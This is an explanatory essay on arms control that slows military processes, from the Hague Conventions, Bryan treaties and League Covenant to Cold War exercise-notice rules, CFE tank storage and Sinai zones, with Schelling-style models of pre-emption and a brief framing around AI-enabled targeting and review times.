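# Arms control that slows military processes, and whether it could apply to AI-enabled command and targeting

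## What slowing a military process means, and why haste is dangerous

Arms control is restraint that states accept on their own military power, in cooperation with countries they might fight. The best-known examples are treaties that cap or abolish weapons, but some measures mainly slow military processes. They lengthen the time it takes to go to war, mass an army near a border or launch a missile, which gives leaders more chance to learn what is happening before they act. AI has recently given the problem of haste a new form. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) lists the speed of AI-enabled warfare among the risks that researchers now see to stability between nuclear powers.

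### What counts as arms control, and what counts as slowing

Larsen (2009), in *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, defines arms control as any agreement among states to regulate some aspect of their military capability, including the readiness of forces as well as their number and type. His definition allows for unilateral steps and unspoken cooperation. The field's founders defined arms control just as broadly. Donald Brennan's 1961 definition, quoted in Michael Krepon's *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), included how states use their forces in periods of calm, tension and war.

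So a treaty counts as arms control, and so does a political commitment with no legal force. A step that one state takes alone counts only if that state hopes its rival will follow. *Arms Control and Arms Race* says that "unilateral arms control is an oxymoron". The economist Thomas Schelling thought these matched steps might turn out to be the main form of arms control. His essay *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling 2005, first published in 1960) pointed to the pause in nuclear testing that the United States and the Soviet Union were then observing without any signed document. Each side expected the other to resume testing if it did, and that expectation restrained them as a treaty would have. American bomber patrols likewise stayed behind lines that Soviet observers could presumably recognise. Many measures of this sort are called confidence-building measures, which are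 steps such as notification, observation or communication that reduce the risk of war by mistake.

A state can slow an operation, such as mobilising reservists, launching a missile or choosing a target, or it can slow an arms build-up. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 slowed a build-up by pausing the construction of new battleships for ten years, and the test ban of 1963 did so by making new nuclear weapons harder to develop. Davis (1988), in *Toward a Conceptual Framework for Operational Arms Control in Europe's Central Region*, similarly distinguished "operational" arms control, which affects what forces do and how ready they are, from "structural" arms control, which affects their size and composition. The subject here is the slowing of operations, because a pause in shipbuilding may save a lot of money and reduce ill feeling, but it doesn't give commanders more time to act in a crisis.

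In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) recounts Schelling's 1985 complaint that the superpowers had argued over numbers of weapons and neglected how ready the weapons were, how fast they arrived and whether they could be recalled after launch. Cameron's explanation is that the two governments wanted other things from arms control. He argues that the 1963 test ban, for example, served largely to settle a dispute over Berlin and a possible West German nuclear bomb.

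### Latency, throughput and decision time

"Faster" and "slower" can refer to either latency (how long one job takes from start to finish) or throughput (how many jobs are finished in a given time). Suppose a café's only barista takes four minutes to make a coffee, so the café makes fifteen an hour. If the owner hires three more baristas, throughput rises to sixty an hour, but each customer still waits four minutes. If she buys a machine that halves the work, latency and throughput both improve. A customer whose train leaves in three minutes cares more about that deadline than about either figure.

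In military terms, latency is how long one decision takes, and throughput is how many decisions or strikes a force completes in a given period. The customer's three minutes correspond to decision time, the time people have between learning of a threat or target and having to act on it. When decision time is shorter than the latency of a careful decision, people have to decide carelessly, decide in advance, or hand the decision to something faster.

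A rule can lengthen the time each action takes without reducing the number of actions, or the reverse. A minimum review time requires a person to spend at least a set time reviewing an action before approving it, but a headquarters can add reviewers and approve as many actions as before. A rate cap limits how many actions a system or unit may take in a given period, but each action can still be just as hurried.

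Both rules come up in discussions of two kinds of military software. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a person to accept or reject. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) quotes a similar definition from the Pentagon in 2012. Extra time does not help a reviewer with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite signs that it is wrong. Meaningful human control therefore requires that people have not only time but also the information and authority to judge and stop an attack.

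### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Haste can cause a war that neither side wants if each hurries to strike first for fear that the other is about to. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), a paper for the research institute RAND, gave this problem its standard form. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first edition 1960) opens the same analysis with a burglary. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be glad for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and the other may be about to for the same reason.

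The same situation between two countries needs four costs, here seen from one side.

| | Enemy holds back | Enemy attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | b |
| **Attack** | a | c |

Let p be the chance, as this country's leaders see it, that the enemy will attack. If they hold back, their expected cost is pb. If they attack, it is pc + (1 − p)a. Attacking is the cheaper course when pb is larger than pc + (1 − p)a, which rearranges to:

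p > a / (a + b − c)

The term a is the loss from attacking a country that would not have attacked you. The difference b − c is the loss from waiting when the enemy was going to attack. Schelling gives the same rule in a footnote, where attacking is the better choice once the odds of an enemy attack exceed a divided by b − c.

Suppose a is 50, b is 100 and c is 80. Waiting when an attack is coming adds 20 to a country's losses, so striking first makes sense only if leaders think the chance of an attack is above 50/70, or about 71%. If c falls to 40, because a force that fires early destroys much of what would otherwise have hit it, waiting wrongly adds 60 and the threshold drops to 50/110, or about 45%. Neither country has become more hostile, and peace is still the best outcome for both, but leaders now have reason to strike even if they think an attack is slightly less likely than not.

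In this model, b − c is the premium on haste, the advantage a side expects from acting before its opponent. Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. In 1985 the US Office of Technology Assessment, as quoted by Altmann and Sauer, described a weapon as destabilising if it adds incentives to attack in a crisis, particularly to attack before there is time to collect reliable information.

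A delay that binds both sides helps by reducing b − c. If both countries keep their missiles in a state from which a launch takes a day of visible work, a country that holds back can see the enemy's preparations and begin its own, so it loses little by waiting. If b falls from 100 to 85 while a stays at 50 and c at 80, the threshold rises from 71% to 91%.

A limit that binds only one country can bring both countries nearer to war, even if it is well meant. An enemy attack would now catch the slower country helpless, so its b rises to, say, 130. Its threshold then falls to 50%, which gives it more reason than before to strike early. Its rival now faces an opponent that cannot respond in time, so the rival's a may fall from 50 to 30, which would lower its threshold from 71% to 60%.

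Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, had a similar worry. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), he called the threshold the "critical risk" and used a simpler version of the calculation, in which striking first has the same payoff whatever the enemy is doing. He applied it to a plan to put unprotected, fixed, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. These missiles would do the Soviet Union great harm if fired first, but a surprise attack would destroy them on the ground. The plan would therefore give Soviet leaders more to lose by waiting and American leaders more to gain by striking first, which would lower the critical risk for both. Ellsberg preferred submarines and sheltered or mobile missiles, which could survive an attack without adding much to America's ability to launch one. In the limiting case, striking first is no better than striking second, so even certainty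 that an attack is coming gives no reason to pre-empt it.

The effect of a delay depends on what it slows as well as whom it binds. Schelling argued that a country should sometimes blunt its own capacity for surprise, openly and at its own expense, because the enemy's fear of that capacity is part of the danger. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the same vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. Losing surprise raises a, the loss a country suffers by attacking one that holds back. If that loss becomes as large as the loss from a war that both sides start, a rises from 50 to 80 in the example, and the threshold rises from 71% to 80%. Forces that are slow to attack steady both countries if they are hard to destroy, but unsettle them if they are easy to destroy.

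Cutting the number of weapons also doesn't have the same effect as slowing them. Schelling imagined a country that needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, against an attacker whose missiles each have an even chance of destroying one. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. The attacker needs more than 800 if the country has 400, and more than 2,400 if it has 800. A treaty that took both sides from 800 to 200 would leave each more exposed to a first strike and more afraid to wait. Schelling thought this example was too simple to be much of an argument for arms races.

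Some slow steps create pressure to act quickly. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted on the blog Isegoria (2026), Schelling considers missiles that take fifteen minutes or an hour to fuel and cannot stay fuelled for long. Once leaders order the fuelling, they must fire soon or end up less ready than if they had done nothing. He compares this to the railway mobilisations of July 1914. De-alerting, which means reversible changes that lengthen the time needed to launch a nuclear weapon, raises the same worry. Its critics fear a re-alerting race, in which both sides rush to make those weapons ready again during a crisis.

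Schelling found that fear of attack does not feed on itself between calculating players who both know the odds, although he had set out to show that it does, through each side's guesses about what the other thinks it will do. He valued peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a war that both sides start at 0 and being the victim at −0.5. With those values, a side does better to attack if it puts the chance of being attacked above 50%. If each side has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, both hold back. If one side's chance rises to 80%, both attack, the steadier country in self-defence and the other because it expects that. No outcome lies between mutual restraint and mutual attack, so a small change in the premium on haste may have no effect for years and then, in a crisis, determine whether both sides attack.

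It is hard to say how many wars have begun this way. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* estimates that 19% to 33% of the 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars were pre-emptive or preventive, with 29% as the best guess. That includes both wars that began from fear of an imminent attack and wars that began from fear of a rival's growing strength over years. Delay mainly affects fear of an imminent attack, so the share of wars it might have affected is smaller than these figures.

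### What waiting buys

The spiral of fear comes back once the players have to rely on imperfect warning. For example, a sensor might detect 99% of missile attacks and give a false alarm in 0.1% of the watch periods without one. If the chance of an attack in any one period is 1 in 100,000, then when the sensor goes off, the chance that an attack is happening is about 1%, though most people would guess that it is very likely.

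Over ten million watch periods, there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only 99 of its roughly 10,100 alarms would correspond to real attacks.

Now the watch officer has time to check a second sensor, equally accurate and independent of the first. It would confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks and only about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms. If it also detects an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises to 98 in 108, about 91%. If it doesn't, the chance drops to about 0.01%. The first alarm alone meant little, but with a few more minutes the officer can be nearly sure whether an attack is under way.

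By the threshold formula, a 1% chance of being under attack would justify attacking only if wrongly waiting were about a hundred times as bad as wrongly attacking. That 1% assumes a quiet day. In a grave crisis, leaders might put the chance of attack at 1 in 100 before any alarm. A single alarm would then raise it to 91%, well past the 71% threshold above. Waiting for a second sensor is most valuable in such a crisis, when everyone feels least able to wait, because the chance falls back to about 9% if that sensor shows nothing.

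All of this assumes that the sensors err independently, so that an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. Real sensors may well not meet that condition, since two radars can track the same flock of birds, and two satellites can run the same faulty software or report through the same computer. If the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, only 98 of about 5,100 double alarms are real attacks, or 2% rather than 91%. Waiting for confirmation from a sensor that shares the first one's faults therefore uses up the available time and raises confidence while adding almost no information.

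Launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before it lands, leaves little time to decide. Altmann and Sauer put the interval in the Cold War at 10 to 30 minutes. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, argued that accidents lead to war only through the decisions they provoke. If striking an hour sooner brings no advantage, a government can wait for better evidence, and its enemy, knowing this, has less reason to panic. Schelling wanted weapons that could survive an attack more than he wanted quicker warning, because a government whose force can respond in fifteen minutes faces an awful choice with every warning.

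Better warning can even make things worse. Schelling observed that, for a given budget, making a system less likely to mistake a bomber for a seagull makes it more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber. A country that grows more afraid will demand less evidence before it reacts, which raises its chance of attacking by mistake. Its rival notices and adjusts in the same direction, producing the mutual aggravation that did not arise between the calculating players. Both would be safer if their systems were less sensitive. In one symmetrical version of the model, two sides required to have identical systems would do best with no warning system at all.

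Schelling raised two serious arguments against slowing down in *Arms and Influence*. An enemy who believes that a country will wait until the bombs have landed may be less afraid to drop them. Some danger may also keep governments careful, as a canoe can be safer than a rowboat if the passengers sit still. The first argument is strong for weapons that cannot survive an attack, but much less so for those that can. The second is a weaker argument for haste, because caution may keep leaders out of a crisis but does not help an officer who has four minutes to decide whether a blip is a missile.

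### Three questions for each precedent

The argument so far gives three tests for every historical measure: whether delay was its purpose, whether it bound both sides, and whether it could be observed.

A measure's purpose matters because many measures slowed something by accident. A state that cut its missiles to save money or please an ally may have lengthened a crisis without caring whether it did, so its example is weak evidence of whether states will accept slowness for its own sake. It also matters whether both sides were bound because, as the arithmetic above shows, a delay that is stabilizing when two countries adopt it together endangers a country that adopts it alone while its forces are exposed.

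Visibility is the hardest of the three. A restraint that the enemy cannot observe does nothing to lower his estimate of p. Schelling doubted that rivals could enforce a bargain to make their warning systems less sensitive, because what matters is "how long one will wait to be 'sure'", and a rule for a future decision has no outward sign. He also noticed that unwritten limits tend to hold when they are simple and all-or-nothing, such as no tests or no nuclear weapons, and to weaken when they are matters of degree. A waiting period measured in minutes is a matter of degree. An inspector can check that a warhead is stored miles from its missile, but he has no comparable way to check that a general intends to wait.

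## Compulsory waiting before war

The oldest way to slow a military process by agreement is to make governments wait before they go to war. A dispute that seems worth a war in its first week may not seem so after an inquiry, and a delay gives mediators time to find terms. Governments wrote three versions of this rule between 1907 and 1919, with waits ranging from none to about a year.

### A warning without a wait

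Hague Convention III of 1907 required states to give warning before going to war but set no waiting period, so a government could deliver its declaration and open fire a minute later. Its first article, in the text kept by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, bars states from starting hostilities without "previous and explicit warning", either a declaration of war with reasons or an ultimatum threatening to declare war. The duty to warn applied only between states that had joined the convention.

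The Dutch delegation wanted to require 24 hours between a declaration of war and the first hostile act. A committee of the conference rejected the idea by sixteen votes to fourteen, with five abstentions, according to a cable in the Auckland Star's *Hague Conference* (1907). Seven weeks later the committee unanimously adopted the French text, as the Press Association's *The Peace Convention* reported.

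The cable does not explain why the Dutch proposal was defeated, but some governments may have voted no to keep the option of a surprise attack. Three years earlier, Japan had opened its war with Russia by sending torpedo boats against the Russian fleet at Port Arthur. British naval planners thought Germany might attack Britain the same way, according to *Pre-war Military Planning* (2019), an entry in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. A day's notice would have given a fleet time to leave harbour.

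The Spectator (1907) argued that even a warning with no minimum waiting period would make Britain safer. Some foreigners suspected the British of planning unprovoked attacks, and the magazine observed that people who fear an attack are likely to attack first. Schelling described the same reciprocal fear half a century later. But a warning that may come only a minute before the first shot does very little to calm this fear.

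### A year to investigate

William Jennings Bryan, the US Secretary of State from 1913 to 1915, sought to delay war through "cooling-off" treaties that sent every kind of dispute to a standing commission. According to *Bryan Treaties*, each of the two countries named one of its own citizens and one foreigner, and those four chose a fifth member from neither country. The commission had a year to report, and the two governments promised not to fight in the meantime. Either government could refer a dispute to the commission, and some of the treaties allowed the commission to start work on its own initiative.

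Earlier arbitration treaties had usually exempted questions of honour and vital interest, which are the questions countries go to war over. Bryan's treaties could include them because his commissions only issued reports. A government that signed agreed only to wait for the report, and could then act as it liked.

Bryan's peace treaties were easy for governments to sign. *Secretary Bryan's Peace Plan*, in the *American Journal of International Law*, counted 21 treaties by July 1914. According to *The Bryan Peace Treaties*, the US Senate approved 18 of them on 13 August, nine days after Britain entered the First World War. A later comment, also titled *Secretary Bryan's Peace Plan*, reported that 35 countries had accepted the plan in principle and 30 had signed, including Britain, France, Russia and China. About two-thirds of the 30 treaties eventually came into force.

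The five countries that had accepted the principle without signing were Austria-Hungary, Belgium, Cuba, Germany and Haiti. Bryan tried hard to get Germany to sign. In a telegram of 17 August, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Germany (Gerard)* (1914), he offered to change the wording if Germany would keep the principle. *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Guthrie)* (1914) shows that by October his department was also sounding out Japan. Neither Germany nor Japan signed. The United States therefore had to wait a year before going to war with Britain in any dispute over the British blockade, but had no such obligation in its dispute with Germany over submarines, and it went to war with Germany in 1917.

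The United States was a party to every one of the treaties, so none was between two European rivals. Governments have used the treaties' procedures only once, when the United States and Chile settled compensation in 1992 for the murder of the exiled Chilean politician Orlando Letelier in Washington. The thirty signatures are good evidence only that states will promise to wait before fighting a country they don't expect to fight.

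### July 1914

The next version of the rule came out of the 1919 peace settlement, and its supporters were thinking of how the First World War began. Woodrow Wilson told American audiences that year that a short period of open discussion would have prevented the war. His claim is easy to believe because the crisis moved so quickly. On 23 July 1914 Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept an ultimatum over the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. It declared war on Serbia five days later, and by 4 August Germany, Russia, France and Britain were also at war. Russia had asked for a longer deadline and Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, had repeatedly proposed a conference, but Austria-Hungary refused both.

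Austria-Hungary's government itself had not hurried. Annika Mombauer's *July Crisis 1914*, in 1914-1918-online, describes how its ministers spent nearly four weeks on the ultimatum, with German encouragement, and made it deliberately unacceptable. They waited partly because many soldiers were on harvest leave, and partly because they wanted the French president to be at sea, returning from Russia, when the ultimatum arrived. So there was time for an inquiry between the murder and the ultimatum, but the other governments didn't know how badly they needed one.

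After that, the armies' preparations began to use up the time. A continental army kept most of its men at home as reservists. To fight, it had to call them up, equip them and send them to the frontier by rail, on schedules that staff officers had spent years perfecting. Planners everywhere believed that the first country to finish could strike before its enemy was ready.

Mobilisation in 1914 was slow by later standards. Austria-Hungary ordered mobilisation against Serbia on 25 July but did not begin it until the 28th. Rauchensteiner explains in *The First World War* that a weekend fell in between and that the rules required an alarm period of at least 24 hours to secure the borders and railways. Recruits then had the first day free to settle their private affairs.

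The danger came from how the plans fitted together. Germany meant to defeat France first, while Russia was still assembling its army. *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia* (Sass, 2014) puts the time planned for this at about six weeks. Each day that Russia prepared while Germany waited left Germany less time to beat France before the Russian army was ready, so the pressure on Germany to act quickly grew. On 28 July Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, warned his government that its military position was getting worse by the day.

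Van Evera (1984) argues that part of this premium was imaginary. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large advantage, yet Europeans increasingly believed that attackers would win quickly. However, German planning papers that surfaced after the Cold War show that most German commanders expected a long war. They still kept their plan for a quick attack, because it might work and, if it failed, they would at least hold the industrial regions of Belgium and northern France.

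The historian A. J. P. Taylor called the result a "war by timetable". According to Ham's *War by train timetable*, Taylor claimed that railway schedules "imposed" war on Europe's statesmen. Ham thinks that stopping the trains once they were moving was hard but technically possible.

The railway evidence is mixed. Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, had promised that he could redirect his trains from Serbia to Russia without much delay if he knew by the fifth day of mobilisation. Rauchensteiner reports that Conrad's staff then announced that mobilisation against Russia could not start before 4 August. This supports Taylor, since leaders who thought they still had a choice found that using it would delay them by days. In Germany, however, the railway staff practised rerouting every year. On 1 August the Kaiser briefly hoped that Britain would stay neutral and wanted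 to send the whole army east. HistoryNet recounts that Moltke was so sure this was impossible that he never asked his railway chief.

The American historian Marc Trachtenberg has long been Taylor's best-known critic on this point, but he accepts part of the argument. In *New Light on 1914?* by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), he calls "largely correct" the argument that Russia's general mobilisation on 30 July cut short a negotiation that would normally have succeeded. But he objects that the negotiation existed only because armies were already moving. Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had backed Austria-Hungary for weeks because he believed Russia was bluffing. He changed course when he learned that Russia had partly mobilised, and at three in the morning on 30 July he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated settlement. Russian ministers had approved secret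 preparations on 24 and 25 July knowing that Germany might respond. In this account, leaders chose to run the risk, and the timetables left them little time to change their minds.

If fear of war makes governments bargain, a rule that makes war impossible for nine months also lets them put off bargaining until the last month. This objection is good against very long waits but weaker against short ones, because in 1914 the fear did produce serious offers, which arrived about a day too late. Even a week's wait might have been enough for Grey's last proposals to reach everyone before Germany had to decide.

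A compulsory delay would not have been enough if German leaders wanted the war. Dale Copeland, who replies to Trachtenberg in the same debate, believes they preferred a continental war to a local one because they expected Russia to grow too strong to beat. He considers the exact order of the mobilisations a distraction. Mombauer takes a middle view, finding that most decision-makers in Vienna and Berlin did not want a European war but were willing to risk one. A delay can help leaders in that position.

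### What Article 12 barred

Under Article 12 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, members agreed to submit any dispute "likely to lead to a rupture" either to arbitration or to inquiry by the League's Council, the small body on which the great powers sat. They also agreed not to go to war until three months after the arbitrators' award or the Council's report. The Council had six months to report, so the wait could last nine months. Arbitrators only had to finish in "a reasonable time". Under Article 11, any member could have the Council summoned at once in an emergency.

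The Covenant often still allowed war after the waiting period. If every Council member except the parties to the dispute agreed on a report, League members could not go to war with a country that complied with it. If they did not all agree, Article 15 let members take whatever action they thought necessary. These rules soon seemed too permissive. In 1928 many of the same governments renounced war altogether in the Pact of Paris, and in 1930 the League of Nations had a committee of eleven jurists work out how to make the Covenant consistent with the Pact.

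Judging by 1914, the worse defect was that Article 12 prohibited war but not mobilisation. If the rule had existed that July, Russia could have spent the nine months assembling its army, and Germany would have lost the lead its plan depended on. A German general would have seen the delay as helping Russia and pressed to attack before it began. A few of Bryan's treaties with Central American states had dealt with this by forbidding both sides to expand their military programmes during an inquiry, but the Covenant contained no such freeze.

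### One pause that held and two that did not

The League had its best success in October 1925. After a shooting on the border, Greek troops marched into Bulgaria. Bulgaria appealed to the League and told its soldiers to offer little resistance. Aristide Briand, the French statesman then presiding over the League's Council, telegraphed both governments to stop. The Council met within days and gave them 24 hours to order their troops home and 60 hours to complete the withdrawal. Foreign military attachés went to the frontier to watch. Greece obeyed, and later paid Bulgaria about £45,000 in compensation after a commission of inquiry found against it.

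The nine-month waiting period had little to do with this. The Council used the emergency procedure of Article 11 and asked for something that an officer at the border could confirm. Greece was also a small country, exposed to the British and French navies, with little to gain from holding a strip of Bulgaria.

Japanese troops began to seize Manchuria, in north-eastern China, on 18 September 1931. Japan never declared war and described its operations as self-defence. Japanese officers there had started the fighting without permission from the cabinet in Tokyo, so the cabinet's promise to wait did not restrain them. In October the Council voted thirteen to one for Japan to withdraw by a fixed date, but under Article 11 Japan's vote against was enough to block the decision.

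China then turned to Article 15, under which a party's own vote did not count. A commission under the Earl of Lytton investigated, and the League's Assembly found against Japan on 24 February 1933, according to the notes in the Office of the Historian's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*. That was seventeen months after the first attack. The period set aside for inquiry had given Japan time to finish the conquest, and Japan had set up and recognised a client state, Manchukuo. The Assembly refused to recognise Manchukuo but imposed no sanctions, and Japan gave notice that it was leaving the League.

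The League moved much faster over Ethiopia. Italian troops invaded on 3 October 1935, and four days later the members of the Council found that Italy had broken Article 12. The breach was clear even on a very literal reading of the rule, because arbitrators had ruled on a border clash between the two countries on 3 September, so Italy had to wait until December at the earliest. Italy had spent much of 1935 shipping an army to its East African colonies during the arbitration.

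This time there was a penalty, but governments enforced it weakly. Article 16 required members to immediately cut off all trade with a state that went to war in breach of the Covenant. As early as 1921 the Assembly had proposed amendments that would let the Council choose the date and postpone the measures for particular members. Those amendments never took effect, but governments acted in much the same spirit when Italy invaded Ethiopia. They applied partial sanctions that left out oil, and they kept the Suez Canal open to Italian ships. Addis Ababa fell in May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions on 15 July.

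Everyone could see the troops in both cases, whereas visibility is a serious problem for rules about warning systems. But Japan could dispute whether the troop movements amounted to a war, which is a reason to tie a waiting rule to an act, such as crossing a frontier, whatever a government calls it. A minimum review time for AI-assisted strikes would likewise need an observable event to mark when the review period begins.

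A waiting rule must also stop preparations during the wait, or the side that prepares faster will benefit from the delay, as Italy did. An outside body must be able to find a breach within days and without the offender's consent. The League did this over Ethiopia but still failed to stop Italy, which valued the conquest more than the trade it lost. A state has much less reason to hurry if it expects to lose whatever it seizes. Greece, for example, had to give back the ground it took and pay for the damage.

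## Advance notice and limits on conventional forces

The League's waiting rule let both sides keep assembling their armies while they waited. During the Cold War, European governments made rules about how forces could be assembled. They agreed to announce large exercises weeks ahead and let foreign officers watch them, and later to lock up part of their armour in fenced depots.

Governments in Cold War Europe feared a surprise attack on land. In 1914 an army needed days or weeks to call up its men, but the armies facing each other across divided Germany were already largely in place. Forces that were not in place could gather under cover of an exercise. The Soviet Union and its allies held manoeuvres in and around Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1968 before invading it in August. In October 1973 Egypt passed off its preparations for crossing the Suez Canal as an annual exercise.

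The rules now belong to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a body of 57 states that includes Russia and the United States. The OSCE describes their original aim as early warning, transparency and the limitation of unusual military activities. Delay was a means to that end. Although a notice rule doesn't physically slow forces, it makes lawful preparation take a long time, so hurried preparation stands out.

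### Six weeks' notice

In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, governments promised advance notice of exercises with 25,000 or more troops and let the host decide whether to invite observers. On Soviet territory, the promise applied only within 250 kilometres of the European borders. Thirty-five states began negotiating in Stockholm in January 1984 and produced a much stricter text for the CSCE (the conference that later became the OSCE), the *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986). The new rules covered Europe as far east as the Urals and took effect on 1 January 1987. They were politically binding, meaning that governments promised to follow them but signed no treaty.

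Under the Stockholm rules, a state had to give all the others written notice at least 42 days before any exercise involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. For a parachute drop or a landing from the sea, the threshold was 3,000 troops. The notice had to give the purpose, dates and area of the exercise, the number of troops and tanks, and the type of divisions taking part. The same rule covered troops who gathered in one place without exercising, so a government could not avoid giving notice by saying that no exercise was taking place.

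Larger exercises needed more warning. By 15 November each year, every state had to send the others a calendar of its notifiable exercises for the following year, and it could not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless the calendar included it. States also had to announce exercises with more than 75,000 troops a year before that calendar was due. A state that wanted to use an 80,000-troop exercise as cover for an invasion therefore had to announce the exercise to the other states, including its target, at least thirteen months ahead.

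Each state could send two observers to the larger exercises. The host had to brief them daily, show them the main combat units and let them stay while the exercise was above the size limit. The host could keep them out of restricted sites, and they needed its approval to use their binoculars.

A state that suspected a hidden exercise could demand an inspection. The other state had to answer within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours, and it could not delay the inspection by disputing the reasons for it. The inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground or the air. But no state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state.

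The rules had one large exemption, for exercises that commanders sprang on their own troops without warning. The state had to notify the others only when the troops began to move, and it had to invite observers only if the exercise lasted more than 72 hours. Armies had a fair reason for wanting this, since six weeks' notice would defeat the purpose of a readiness test. The exemption also let a country that feared an attack put its forces on alert at once, but it was just as useful to a country planning one.

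### Questions and quotas

In 1990 the same states added a way to question unannounced build-ups. The CSCE's *Document of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1990), the first of the Vienna Documents, allowed a worried state to ask another to explain any unusual and militarily significant activity by its forces outside their normal bases. The other state had to reply within 48 hours. If the reply was unsatisfactory, the state that had asked could call a meeting with the other government, or of all the member states, within another 48 hours.

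Later versions lowered the thresholds. By 1999, states had to give notice of military activities involving at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and invite observers to those involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks (CVCE 2005).

The 1999 text also limited how often a state could hold large exercises. It allowed only one with more than 40,000 troops or 900 tanks in three years. In the next size band, which began at 13,000 troops, it allowed up to six a year and no more than three at the same time. In the terms used for AI-assisted strikes, this was a rate cap, while the 42 days' notice lengthened latency. Notice warns neighbours of a particular exercise, but they stop paying attention if large exercises go on all year round, which a quota prevents.

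### Tanks behind fences

In November 1990, NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*. Its preamble gives high priority to eliminating the ability to launch a surprise attack or start a large offensive. The treaty pursued this mainly by cutting weapons. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 other armoured vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Delay was mostly a side effect of these ceilings, since a smaller army must bring in more reinforcements before it can attack.

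The zones would have slowed an attack more directly. Each alliance could have 16,500 tanks in active units, but only 7,500 of them in a central area made up of Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and the Low Countries. The other 9,000 had to stay further back or on the flanks. To use those tanks against West Germany, a Soviet commander would have had to move many of them more than a thousand kilometres by rail, and analysts could have counted the trains in satellite images. Separate limits for the northern and southern flanks stopped either side from moving the excess to the borders of Norway or Turkey.

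The remaining 3,500 tanks that each alliance could own had to go into storage. Delay was clearly the purpose here. The treaty, as published by Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO (1993), requires a continuous fence at least 1.5 metres high around each site, with no more than three gates for equipment. The sites could not house combat units or have firing ranges. Apart from a few vehicles out for repair, nothing could leave without 42 days' notice to every other party. Even then, each alliance could have only 550 stored tanks out at once, and had to return them within 42 days.

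The most specialised limit was on armoured bridge-layers, vehicles that carry a folding bridge and set it down under fire. Central Europe is full of rivers and canals, and a retreating defender blows up the bridges. An attacking column with enough bridge-layers can carry on within minutes instead of waiting for engineers. The treaty allowed each alliance 740 in active units. Any others had to go into the fenced depots under the same 42-day rule, with no more than 50 out at a time. A government could take them out immediately if a flood had destroyed civilian bridges.

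This is about as close as conventional arms control has come to the kind of delay Schelling favoured, because it slows attack more than defence. Defenders also need bridges to counter-attack, but their tanks can wait in ambush without crossing a river, whereas tanks advancing on a foreign capital probably have to cross several.

### Distance in the Sinai

Egypt and Israel put distance between their armies for the same purpose. In 1973 only the width of the Suez Canal separated them, so the first Egyptian troops reached Israeli positions almost at once. The 1979 peace treaty divided the Sinai into zones. Egypt could keep one mechanised division of up to 22,000 troops and 230 tanks in the zone beside the canal. A broad zone to the east was limited to lightly armed border units, and a zone along the Israeli frontier was open only to civil police and international observers. Israel accepted a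 limit of 4,000 troops and no tanks in a narrow strip on its own side.

An Egyptian armoured force would therefore start well over 100 kilometres from Israel. At 20 kilometres an hour, it would need at least five hours to reach the border unopposed, and it would have to cross open desert where even one tank is a violation. Five hours is much less than 42 days, but the distance would still delay an attack if Egypt broke the limits, whereas a broken notice rule provides no notice.

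The zones have outlasted the European rules. Egypt has sent extra forces into the Sinai to fight militants, largely with Israel's consent, and Israeli officials have sometimes complained that it sent too many. The zones are only one reason the peace has lasted; others include American aid to both countries.

### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose a European government in the late 1990s plans an exercise with 50,000 soldiers and 1,000 tanks, some of them taken from storage, to begin on 1 September. The government secretly intends to turn the exercise into an invasion. If it follows every rule, its neighbours learn of the exercise in these steps.

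| Deadline | What the government must do | Notice before 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November, two years earlier | Report any exercise with more than 40,000 troops or 900 tanks | About 21 months |
| 15 November, one year earlier | List the exercise in its annual calendar | About 9½ months |
| 21 July | Send details of units, area and dates, and announce which tanks will leave storage | 42 days |
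| 1 September | Admit observers once more than 13,000 troops are taking part | None |

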